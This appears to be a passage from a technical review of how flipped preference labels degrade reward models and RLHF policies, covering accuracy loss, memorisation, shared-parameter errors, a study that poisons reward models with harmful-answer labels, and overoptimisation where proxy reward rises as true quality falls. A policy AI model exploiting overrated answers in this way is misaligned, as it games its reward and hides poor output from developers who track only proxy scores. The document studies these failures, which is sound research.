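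Im and Li also analyze uncertain labels, where the annotator prefers the better answer with probability σ(true margin / ω). A larger ω makes the choices more random, and most errors fall on close pairs, as they do in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They convert ω into a flip rate and prove the same limit on mistakes, except that the tolerable rate is lower by C/d for some constant C. They consider this difference insignificant for Llama models, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers.

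For a reward model with unlimited data, uncertain labels of this kind would do less harm than random flips. The learned margin is the true margin divided by ω, so ω = 2 halves every margin. The learned margins have no ceiling and still add up across pairs, and A still scores higher than B even if nobody has compared them.

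## How much worse does a reward model judge prompts it has never seen?

Randomly flipping 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowers a reward model's pairwise accuracy on new prompts by about 1 percentage point. Flipping 20% of a dataset's labels lowers accuracy by about 1 to 14 points, depending on the training data and the test. Some of these losses are probably larger than measured, because test labels can be wrong too.

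### A slow fall, then a fast one

Earlier, in 2024, Shen and colleagues concluded that randomly flipping preference labels did not affect reward models' performance until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped. They trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a set of people's votes between chatbot answers. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

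Reporting accuracy as a share of the best accuracy understates the damage, because guessing already gives 50%. If the best accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 95.4% of it scores 66.8% and retains most of the 20-point lead over guessing. A model that keeps 78.9% scores about 55% and loses three-quarters of that lead. Llama2-7B kept 78.9% on HH-RLHF. The chat version kept 92.7%, but its developers had already tuned it partly on HH-RLHF.

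Wu measured the decline in smaller steps. Wu trained reward models for one pass over all 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF and tested them on 8,552 held-out pairs with unflipped labels. DeBERTa was trained five times at each flip rate, using a different random seed each time. Its accuracy was about 67% without added flips. It was 0.9 percentage points lower with 10% flips, 2.5 lower with 20%, 4.5 lower with 30% and 17.4 lower with 50%, at which point the labels carry no information.

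Margins shrink at much lower flip rates than accuracy does. Flipping 16% of the labels halves DeBERTa's average margin, but interpolating between Wu's results gives an accuracy loss of only about 2 points at that rate. The reward model ranked 39% of test pairs correctly with high confidence when no labels were flipped, and almost none when 50% were. High-confidence mistakes did not become more common.

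Calibration error is no better as a warning sign, since it can fall as more labels are flipped, as it did in Shen and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback. They entered every pair twice, once in each order, so a reward model that gave every answer a 50% chance of being preferred would have no calibration error, even though it would be useless for choosing between answers.

A second experiment on HH-RLHF gives similar results. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two passes through the data. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 68.1% with no labels flipped, 66.5% with 20% flipped and 60.0% with 40% flipped.

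In both experiments, each further batch of flips does more damage than the one before. This makes sense if flips act like lost data. For near-tied pairs, flipping 30% of the labels is roughly like training on 16% of the dataset, by the factor (1 − 2ε)². Shen and colleagues reached over 95% of full accuracy with only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF, and Wu's models kept a similar share, about 93%, with 30% flips. At 40% flips, the equivalent share of the data falls to 4%, and at 50% it is zero.

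### When the test labels are wrong too

Wu and Zhang and colleagues left the HH-RLHF test labels alone, so those labels presumably contain about as many errors as the original training labels. Suppose a reward model picks the better answer with probability a, and a share η of the test labels is wrong at random. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

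measured accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = ½ + (1 − 2η)(a − ½).

If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 70%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 67.5%. A real loss of 5 points is therefore measured as 2.5 points, and even a perfect reward model would score 75%.

If 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, the losses of 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points that Wu measured correspond to true losses of about 1.8, 5 and 9 points. Wu estimates that only 10 to 15% of the labels are wrong, which would make the true losses about 1.25 to 1.4 times the measured ones.

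The formula also limits how noisy the test labels can be. No reward model can score above 1 − η if the errors are random, and Zhang and colleagues' model scored 68.1%. Random errors could therefore affect at most about 32% of the test labels, which is below the 37% and 39% that some estimates of HH-RLHF's noise imply.

A reward model could exceed that limit by learning the annotators' mistakes. If crowdworkers often choose the longer answer when it is worse, a reward model that learns this pattern from the training labels will make the same mistakes that appear in the test labels. Its measured accuracy would then be too high, and the correction above would no longer apply.

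Random errors in the test labels shrink a reward model's accuracy margin over 50% by the same factor at every training flip rate. The fraction of that margin left at a given flip rate therefore doesn't depend on the test-label error rate η, which makes it a fairer way to compare datasets than the number of percentage points lost.

### Cleaner training data can lose more

Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment on UltraFeedback and on Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 preference pairs. They also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. The table gives their accuracy figures and the share of the lead over 50% that remained, which is calculated from those figures.

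| Training data | Test data | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips | Lead kept at 20% | Lead kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 91% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% | 95% | 87% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% | 76% | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | doubtful | 93% | doubtful |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% | 57% | 31% |

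A reward model that judged every new pair by copying the label of the most similar training pair would copy the flipped labels too. Its lead would shrink to 1 − 2ε of its original size, which is 60% with 20% flips and 20% with 40% flips. A reward model that averaged over enough similar pairs would keep its whole lead. With 20% flips, the Skywork model keeps about as much of its lead as it would by copying, and the HH-RLHF model is much closer to the result of averaging.

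Wrong test labels can't explain this difference, because both models were scored on the same benchmark. More likely, the HH-RLHF model's score had less room to fall. Even without flips, it got fewer than half of RewardBench's hard chat questions right, and most of its lead came from ordinary chat and safety. The Skywork model started at 74% on hard chat and 84% on reasoning, and flipping 20% of the training labels cut its reasoning score to 63%. Skywork's pairs were chosen for particular skills and fields of knowledge, so perhaps only a few pairs teach each distinction, leaving few correct labels to offset the wrong ones.

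Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, so the exact figures need some caution. The UltraFeedback result for 40% flips is marked doubtful because its scores exactly match those of the HH-RLHF model trained without flips, which looks like a copying mistake. The HH-RLHF model's reasoning score also rose from 64% to 70% to 72% as more labels were flipped. Flipped labels can't have improved its reasoning, so the benchmark scores must vary by several points for other reasons.

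The size of the Skywork drop depends partly on how one averages the benchmark scores. A plain average of the four category scores gives 83.8% with no labels flipped, 72.7% with 20% flipped and 61.6% with 40% flipped. The drop at 20% is then 11 points instead of 14. At 40%, it is more than 20 points with either average, which is hard to attribute to chance.

This result conflicts with Shen and colleagues' suggestion that better datasets tolerate more noise. In their experiments, HH-RLHF, probably the noisiest of the four datasets, kept the smallest share of its accuracy for three of the four models. Its existing label errors could explain this. If 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels raises the total to 40%, close to the 50% expected from random labels. The same flipping raises a dataset with 6% wrong labels to only 32%.

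Low baseline noise should therefore help, other things being equal. But Skywork-Reward differs from HH-RLHF in size and content as well as quality, and reward models trained on it start with much higher accuracy, which leaves more room to fall. So adding errors to a carefully cleaned dataset may reduce accuracy more than it seems to with HH-RLHF.

### Small datasets and repeated passes

Skywork-Reward has half as many pairs as HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on it has fewer pairs over which to average out wrong labels. Repeated passes over the data could make this worse because the model could learn individual flipped labels. An experiment with a very small dataset and five passes should show both problems.

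Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about 8,700 answer pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The dataset's labels have seven levels, from −3 to +3, which record which answer is better and by how much. The researchers replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random. Their loss function learns the boundaries between the levels, so the experiment doesn't directly test the Bradley–Terry loss.

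Replacing a label at random is milder than flipping it, because three of the seven levels still favour the answer the annotator preferred. Three favour the other answer, and one is a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels reverses 10.7% of the clear preferences and turns 3.6% into ties. This cuts the surplus of right labels over wrong ones by a quarter, as 12.5% ordinary flips would. The table converts the other replacement rates to flip rates in the same way. A second benchmark, RM-Bench, covers chat, maths, code and safety.

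| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | Flip rate with the same surplus | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

At 25% replacement, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues write that it matches the baseline, and the RewardBench loss may be due to chance. In a separate test, they moved labels up or down by one level, which can create a tie but can't reverse a preference. The RewardBench score was 80.8% when they moved 75% of the labels and 84.6% when they moved all of them, so scores can vary by about 4 points without any reversed labels.

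With 50% of the labels replaced, the model kept 75% of its lead on RewardBench and 84% on RM-Bench. If it had simply copied the labels, it would have kept 50%. The model did not learn to follow every wrong label in five passes over a small dataset, and when all the labels were random, even its accuracy on the training labels barely improved. The loss function and the model's earlier instruction tuning may partly explain this.

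Across studies, models trained for more passes don't consistently lose more either. With 20% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues' model lost less after two passes than Wu's did after one. But Zhang's model was about 35 times as large, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a second pass.

Evidence on model size is mixed too. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, since halving the margin took twice the flip rate for Gemma as for the smaller DeBERTa. In Shen and colleagues' results, however, the base version of Llama2-7B kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the 350-million and 1-billion-parameter models on all four datasets. That may be because larger models started with higher accuracy.

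All these reward models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Pan and colleagues used language models of up to 72 billion, but kept them frozen and trained a small network on the vectors they produced. After training on flipped PKU-SafeRLHF labels, the mean squared error on single answers was 0.087 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.078 with the 72-billion one. Better vectors would lower the error even on clean labels, so the lower error doesn't show that flipped labels do less harm to large models.

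### Preferences that change without changing accuracy

A reward model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when the answer it scores higher changes on many pairs. Wu compared models trained with flipped labels to a model trained on the original labels. The model trained with flips scored a different answer higher on 11.3% of test pairs when 10% of the labels were flipped, 20.4% when 30% were flipped and 43.7% when 50% were flipped.

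The flips may not have caused most of the 11.3% disagreement, which is much larger than the 0.9-point loss in accuracy. Two reward models trained on identical labels but with different seeds will also disagree on some pairs, especially where the answers are nearly tied. Wu doesn't report how often this happens, so we can't subtract it from the 11.3% to isolate the effect of the flips.

If 11.3% of the preferences changed and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, then 6.1% of the 8,552 pairs (about 520) went from right to wrong and 5.2% (about 445) went from wrong to right. Retraining with a new seed would also change preferences in nearly equal numbers both ways, so much of the 11.3% could be ordinary variation between training runs.

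Some of it does come from the flips. Comparing all five seeds at once, Wu found a statistically significant difference between models trained with 10% flips and those trained without them (p < 0.01). The test doesn't measure the size of that difference, which could be anywhere from about 1% of pairs to the full 11.3%. The effect is clearer at 30% flips, which would have added about 9 points even if seeds alone accounted for 11.3%. Comparing the five DeBERTa models trained without added flips with one another would show how much seeds alone contribute, and would require no new training.

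Flips also seem to make reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 without added flips, 0.22 with 10% and 0.29 with 30%. Length is easy to detect and differs in most pairs, so a reward model may still learn to prefer longer answers when noise keeps it from learning subtler qualities. With 50% flips, however, the correlation fell to 0.15. Wu also reports a figure of 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation, a different measure from the others.

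### Below 10%

The lowest rate of added flips is 10% in Wu's experiment, the equivalent of 12.5% in Afsharrad and colleagues', and 20% in Zhang and colleagues'. Im and Li's DPO experiments include a 5% setting, but they use statements about AI behaviour and no separate reward model. The likely loss of accuracy at flip rates of 1 to 5% therefore has to be extrapolated, and the estimate depends heavily on what one extrapolates from.

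On the optimistic estimate, flipping 1% of the labels is roughly like discarding 4% of the dataset, and flipping 5% is like discarding 19%. Shen and colleagues cite a summarisation study in which doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, flipping 1% of the labels would lower accuracy by about 0.06 points, and flipping 5% by about 0.3. The loss would be two to four times as large on PKU-SafeRLHF, where doubling the data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model.

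The pessimistic estimate is based on the Skywork result and the assumption that flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the model's lead over random guessing (50% accuracy) by 1 − 2ε. A model with 83.9% accuracy would then lose about 0.7 percentage points with 1% of labels flipped and 3.4 points with 5% flipped.

A loss of 0.06 points would be very hard to detect. If two reward models disagree on 11.3% of test pairs, as Wu's did, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.113 / n) for n pairs. That is 0.36 points with Wu's 8,552 pairs, and reducing it to 0.03 points, half the loss, would take more than a million pairs. By the same standard, a loss of 0.7 points would need only about 9,000 pairs, so a low-rate experiment on a clean dataset such as Skywork-Reward would be practical. HH-RLHF would be a poor choice because flipping another 1% of its labels would barely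 change its error rate.

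## Why can wrong labels damage answers to prompts that were in the training data?

Wrong labels can damage answers to prompts in the training data because, during PPO, the reward model scores answers that the policy has just written, not only the two that annotators compared. Wrong labels can distort these scores in two ways. The reward model may memorise a wrong label and then overrate new answers to the same prompt that resemble the bad answer the label preferred. Wrong labels on other prompts also change the parameters that produce every score, so the reward model can misjudge answers to a prompt whose own label is right.

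### Familiar prompts, new answers

In the rice example, an annotator compared "a few days" with "three weeks", so those two texts are a seen pair for the reward model. When the policy writes "up to 21 days in a sealed box", the reward model has to score a new answer to a seen prompt. A question about cooked pasta would be an unseen prompt. Neither accuracy on training pairs (seen pairs) nor accuracy on held-out prompts (unseen prompts) measures how well the reward model scores new answers to seen prompts.

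When developers reuse the reward model's training prompts for PPO, the policy mostly writes answers that weren't labelled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and then used the same dataset's prompts for PPO, with the policy writing eight answers to each prompt. It would almost never have reproduced a labelled answer. Even if a policy gave every word of a 100-word answer an 80% probability, it would write that exact text only about twice in 10 billion attempts, although very short answers can recur.

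If developers collect separate prompts for PPO, the reward model scores answers to prompts it wasn't trained on. DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs, but a user who later sends one of those prompts will still usually get a new answer rather than either answer in the pair.

New answers can also differ in style from the labelled ones. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that outdated or mismatched models typically wrote the answers in open-source preference data. It identifies generalisation to unseen prompts, answers and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling.

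In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) distinguish four test scenarios by their prompts and answers, so new answers can be studied separately from new prompts. They attribute reward models' poor generalisation mainly to excessive variation in the lengths of the vectors that represent each text inside the model. Their remedy pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero. Their explanation doesn't involve wrong labels, so measuring how much flipped labels harm the scoring of new answers would require repeating the tests with flips in the training data.

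### Memorising a flipped label

Suppose the label on the rice pair is flipped. From other food questions, the reward model has learned to score "three weeks" 2 points below "a few days". To fit the flipped label by putting "three weeks" 1 point ahead, training has to move the margin by 3 points. For simplicity, assume that it does this only by raising the score of "three weeks".

The score of "up to 21 days" will rise too, because the two answers have similar meanings and the reward model uses the same parameters for both. If this score also started 2 points behind that of "a few days" and rises by 80% as much, it ends up 0.4 points ahead, and PPO will favour "up to 21 days". If it rises by only half as much, it stays 0.5 points behind. In this example, one memorised flip puts every wrong answer that started 2 points behind and receives more than two-thirds of the change ahead of the right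 one.

The number of prompts this kind of error can affect depends on how many pairs each prompt has. With one pair per prompt, flipping 10% of the labels affects 10% of the prompts. If each prompt has four answers, and therefore six pairs, flipping labels independently at the same rate leaves 47% of prompts with at least one wrong label, and a 1% rate leaves 6%. The correct labels on a prompt will often outweigh a single wrong one, so most of these prompts should suffer less than a prompt whose only label is wrong.

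To find out what reward models memorise, Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much a pair's presence in the training data changes the model's prediction of its label. They define

counterfactual memorisation = average P(recorded choice) when the pair was in training − average P(recorded choice) when it was not.

If the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.3 without training on it, counterfactual memorisation is 0.6. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, it is 0.05, because the model predicts the label almost as well without seeing the pair.

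The researchers used two datasets, PRISM, with 57,900 pairs, and COMMUNITY, with 137,000 pairs from English-speaking users in India and the United States. For each dataset, they trained 1-billion-parameter Llama reward models on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each user's pairs together so that a reward model couldn't learn a user's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out pair.

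The reward model gave most pairs a high probability whether or not they were in the training data, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. Memorisation was most common where the user had strongly preferred one answer. On pairs from the training data, the reward model's confidence rose steadily with the strength of the preference, but on held-out pairs it barely changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misallocation because they think a reward model should use general rules for easy choices and memorise only difficult ones. The loss function used for PRISM took the strength of preference into account, which may have contributed to the result, but they found the same pattern in COMMUNITY, where the loss function did not do this.

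Reward models also learned features of how the researchers had built the datasets. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and the reward models learned which models' answers tended to win, then memorised the exceptions. In COMMUNITY, they memorised preferences from people with no more than secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models also tended to favour longer and more complex answers in held-out pairs, so they had to memorise cases where the shorter answer had won.

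Verhoeven and colleagues didn't add flips, so their results don't measure how often reward models memorise wrong labels. Their length result is the most relevant here because, if a longer answer is better and its label is flipped, the pair looks like an exception to the usual pattern, just like a pair in which an annotator really preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that memorises exceptions will probably memorise some flips too. But much of the memorisation they found was extra confidence in choices that the model already tended to get right, which should do less harm.

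Their method also can't separately test new answers to prompts seen in training, because holding out a user removes both that user's prompts and the answers to them from the training data. PRISM could support such a test because its users scored an average of 3.75 answers to each opening prompt. Researchers could train on two of those answers and hold back the others.

### Errors from other prompts

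A reward model can misjudge new answers even if it has memorised no flipped labels. Suppose it adds a fixed amount to an answer's score for being correct and a smaller amount for each unit of length, say 50 words. It learns these amounts from two kinds of comparison made by annotators. In the first, a correct answer is paired with a wrong one of the same length. In the second, two equally correct answers differ in length by one unit. With clean labels, the correct answer wins 95% of the first kind of comparison and the longer answer wins 65% of the second.

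The Bradley–Terry model then gives correctness a weight of log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and each unit of length a weight of log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62. If the policy writes two new answers to a training prompt, a correct one and a wrong one that is four units longer, the correct answer scores higher. Ignoring the length they share, it scores 2.94 and the wrong one scores 4 × 0.62 = 2.48.

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, correct answers win only 86% of the recorded comparisons and longer answers only 62%. The reward model's weight on correctness falls to 1.82 and its weight on length to 0.49. The correct answer now scores 1.82 and the wrong one 1.96, so the model ranks the wrong answer higher even if the prompt's own label is right.

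Flipped labels reverse the order of answers because they shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. The weight on correctness falls by 38% and the weight on length by only 21%, so a smaller advantage in length is enough to outweigh a mistake.

| Flip rate | Weight on correctness | Weight on one unit of length | Extra length needed for a wrong answer to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.94 | 0.62 | more than 4.8 units |
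| 1% | 2.77 | 0.61 | more than 4.6 units |
| 5% | 2.25 | 0.55 | more than 4.1 units |
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.49 | more than 3.7 units |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.36 | more than 3.3 units |

If the wrong answer is four units longer than the correct one, it starts to outrank the correct answer at a flip rate of about 6%. Most comparisons are unaffected, however. At a flip rate of 10%, flips change the result only when the wrong answer is between 3.7 and 4.8 units longer. The correct answer still ranks higher if the difference is smaller, and the wrong answer would rank higher even with clean labels if the difference is larger.

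The reversal also depends on which answers the annotators compared. In the example, they never had to choose between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. If they had compared the four-unit pair, under this model they would have preferred the correct answer 61% of the time, and 59% of the labels would still have favoured it after 10% were flipped. Training on enough such pairs would make the reward model rank the two answers correctly. The danger is greatest for unusual combinations of qualities, which the policy may produce as it is optimised for higher scores. The type of error matters too, because mistakes concentrated on close comparisons would reduce the weight on length more than the weight on correctness.

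The same mechanism may help explain why the scores of Wu's reward models correlated more closely with length as the flip rate rose. In the example, if correctness and length varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation would rise from 0.21 to 0.26 with 10% flips and 0.30 with 30%. The direction matches Wu's results, but the closeness of the figures is an accident of the percentages chosen for the example. The correlation can rise even when the reward model gives fewer points for length, as it does in the example, because the points for correctness fall faster.

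The effect in Wu's experiment was modest, since even the correlation of 0.29 with 30% flips means length accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. Shrinking weights can't explain the whole effect. When half the labels were flipped at random, they carried no information about length, yet the reward models still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. That tendency can't have come from the labels, so it may have come from the language model used to build the reward model. Some of the increase at lower flip rates could have the same source.

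Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, give a far more extreme example of labels on some prompts changing scores on others. They took two 8-billion-parameter reward models already trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs about either medicine or finance. In every pair, the label marked an answer with harmful advice as chosen over one with sound advice.

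Before this extra training, the Llama-based reward model scored the sound answer higher in every test pair. After one pass through the medical pairs, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86.0% of pairs from seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety. After the financial pairs, the figure was 97.3%. A different language model had written the test answers, so the reward model couldn't have relied only on the writing style of the training data. The error spread less to open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, where the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training.

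In a control run, Puri and Prakash used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The reward model's average margin between sound and harmful answers in the test pairs still shrank from 37 points to 3, but the model scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of cases. Narrow training was therefore enough to shrink the margins, but most of them reversed only when the training labels favoured harmful answers. The final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score, barely changed in these runs. The training had instead changed the representations, which the reward model produces with the same parameters for every prompt.

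These labels all pushed in the same direction, whereas random flips push in many directions and partly cancel out. So the experiment shows how far errors can spread through shared parameters, but not how much damage to expect from flipping 1 to 20% of the labels at random. The spread also varied with the training method. After Puri and Prakash applied DPO to the language model behind the Llama reward model, the language model gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 67 to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%. For Qwen, the share rose only from 22.5% to about 30%.

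### What changes when training makes several passes

With a single pass through the data, most of the damage should come through parameters shared across prompts. Further passes give the reward model more chances to memorise individual flipped labels. The difference comes from how strongly each preference pair changes those parameters.

In a set of 100 similar pairs with 10 flipped labels, the pushes from correct and flipped labels balance at a margin of 2.20, so the features the pairs share receive no net push. But each flipped pair still pushes nine times as hard as a correctly labelled one, and if it contains something unusual, such as a rare phrase, no other pair opposes its push on that feature. This push acts once per pass over the training data, so over repeated passes the reward model learns to connect that feature with the wrong choice.

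A low flip rate doesn't prevent this. With one flipped label among 100, the opposing pushes from the flipped and correct labels balance at a margin of 4.60, where the flipped pair pushes 99 times as hard as each correctly labelled pair. Fewer prompts have a wrong label to memorise than at a 10% flip rate, but the push towards memorising each one is slightly stronger.

A memorised flipped label can cause a large error, but the damage should fall mainly on its own prompt and very similar ones. Changes in shared parameters can affect answers to any prompt, but they reverse the order of two answers only where their scores were already fairly close.

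Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained past the point of best accuracy on held-out pairs. That accuracy peaked after one pass through the training data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, and it kept doing so in five runs that continued for ten passes. The researchers interpret these continued drops as a sign that the reward model had memorised all the training data. They updated only about 2% of the model's parameters, which earlier research suggests reduces memorisation, so training every parameter might lead to memorisation sooner.

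How a pair's loss changes over repeated passes can help indicate whether its label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tracked this for HH-RLHF and found that most pairs soon had a low loss. Others kept a high loss, including one in which the chosen answer explained how to hide evidence and the rejected answer refused to help. For a third group, the loss rose and fell from pass to pass. People would also find many of these pairs hard to judge, such as one with two detailed pizza recipes. A loss that rises and falls may mean that the reward model partly learns a label on one pass and that training on other pairs then undoes this.

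These groups can't be used to count wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues put the half of the pairs with the highest average loss in one group and the half with the most variable loss in another, so some pairs could belong to both. A correctly labeled pair can also have a high loss because it is difficult.

In a check with known errors, 40% of the labels were flipped. At the end of training, 78% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels, compared with the 40% expected by chance. Most flipped labels were therefore harder for the reward model to fit than the others. For every 100 pairs, about 31 of the 40 flipped ones were in the high-loss group. The model may have memorised some of the remaining nine, but others were probably near-ties or pairs whose original labels were wrong, so flipping corrected them.

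The 8-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* also barely memorised completely random labels in five passes. Verhoeven and colleagues' much smaller model appears to have memorised its data within ten. How many passes it takes for memorisation to become serious probably depends on the dataset size, learning rate and loss function, so these experiments can't establish a general limit.

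Zhang and colleagues used training prompts for PPO, but they judged the policy's answers to 300 prompts from a test set. Their comparisons therefore don't show how much either kind of damage affects answers to training prompts, or whether the policy does worse on prompts whose labels were flipped.

An extension of their experiment could test whether most of the damage comes from memorisation or through shared parameters. Researchers could flip 10% of the labels, train one reward model for a single pass and another for three, and tune a policy with each. They could then compare answers to training prompts with flipped labels, training prompts with unflipped labels, and held-out prompts. If memorisation causes most of the damage, answers to the prompts with flipped labels should be the worst, and the gap should be wider after three passes than after one. If most of it comes through shared parameters,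 the flips should lower answer quality by about the same amount in all three groups.

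## How does an error in the reward model become worse text?

Errors in the reward model's scores make the policy's answers worse in two ways. Flipped preference labels can shrink the score gaps between good and bad answers, so the policy moves less towards the good ones. They can also leave a bad answer with too high a score, so the policy moves towards that answer.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

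For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy. DPO's loss is derived from the same expression for r.

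Each answer's final probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(r / β). Suppose the starting policy gives good answers to the rice question 30% of the time, ordinary ones 69% and bad ones 1%, and their rewards are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 0.5, the multipliers are e² = 7.39, 1 and e⁻² = 0.14. Dividing by the total gives good answers 76% of the probability, ordinary ones 24% and bad ones 0.05%.

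Under the Bradley–Terry model, randomly flipping 10% of the labels shrinks a margin of 1 to about 0.78. If the three rewards become 0.78, 0 and −0.78, good answers make up 67% of outputs instead of 76%. Their share is 75% when 1% of labels are flipped and 57% when 20% are. Multiplying every reward by 0.78 has the same effect as dividing β by 0.78, so a developer could undo this loss by lowering β to 0.39.

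But an overrated answer does more harm when β is lower. Suppose a memorised flip or an excessive weight on length raises the bad answer's reward from −1 to 2. At β = 0.5, this 3-point error multiplies the answer's weight by e⁶, about 400, and its final probability is 16%. At β = 0.25, the same error multiplies the weight by e¹², about 163,000, and the final probability is 64%.

These figures describe the end point of training, and many runs stop well before it. With Bai and colleagues' KL weight of 0.001, each point of difference in reward would eventually multiply the odds between two answers by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the length of training, rather than the KL penalty, limits how far the odds shift in such a run.

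A rare answer also gains probability slowly at first. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, which has no KL penalty, the training push on an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The average reward in the example is 0.32. The initial push is therefore 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204 for the good answers and 0.01 × 1.68 ≈ 0.017 for the overrated bad one, so early training mostly promotes the good answers.

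Shang and colleagues prove that misjudged answers have little effect if they are rare enough. Training on the faulty rewards and training on the right ones give policies that differ by at most a, in total variation distance, up to time T if the misjudged answers start with a combined probability of no more than

2a / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of answers. Δ is the largest error in the reward, and B is the length of the longest vector representing an answer. The threshold falls exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run can matter in a long one. The proof covers one prompt and a simplified policy.

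### More samples, more chances

Best-of-N has no β, and only the order of the scores matters. If the overrated bad answer has the highest score, best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the N samples. The probability that it appears is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 8% for 8 samples, 15% for 16 and 47% for 64.

A good answer wins if the N samples include at least one good answer and no bad ones. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.69^N, which rises to 87% at N = 8 and falls to 53% at N = 64. The average gold reward, which scores bad answers at their correct value of −1, is 0.29 with one sample, 0.79 with eight and 0.05 with 64.

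Shrinking the margins between rewards does no harm under best-of-N as long as the order stays the same, but a slight overrating can do as much damage as a large one. If the bad answer's reward were 1.1 instead of 2, best-of-N would return it just as often, whereas the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.5 would produce it 3% of the time instead of 16%.

### Overoptimisation

The next table shows how the tuned policy in the same example changes as β falls. The bad answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1.

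| β | Good | Ordinary | Bad | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before tuning | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 41% | 57% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 52% | 44% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 20% | 16% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 1% | 64% | 1.62 | −0.29 |

The proxy and gold rewards both rise at first because the good answers gain far more probability than the bad one. The gold reward peaks at 0.51 near β = 0.63. It then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, a stage called overoptimisation.

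Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the pattern in 2022. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), they found that beyond a certain KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. Developers who watch only the reward and the KL divergence during training would see nothing wrong. The gold score came from another reward model, although *Evaluation Blindness* describes it as human preference. Wen, Lou and colleagues adopted this practice from the 2022 study in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024).

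A rising proxy score is weak evidence of progress in best-of-N too. The highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first eight, and Wu found that the proxy score rose with N even for a reward model trained with half its labels flipped.

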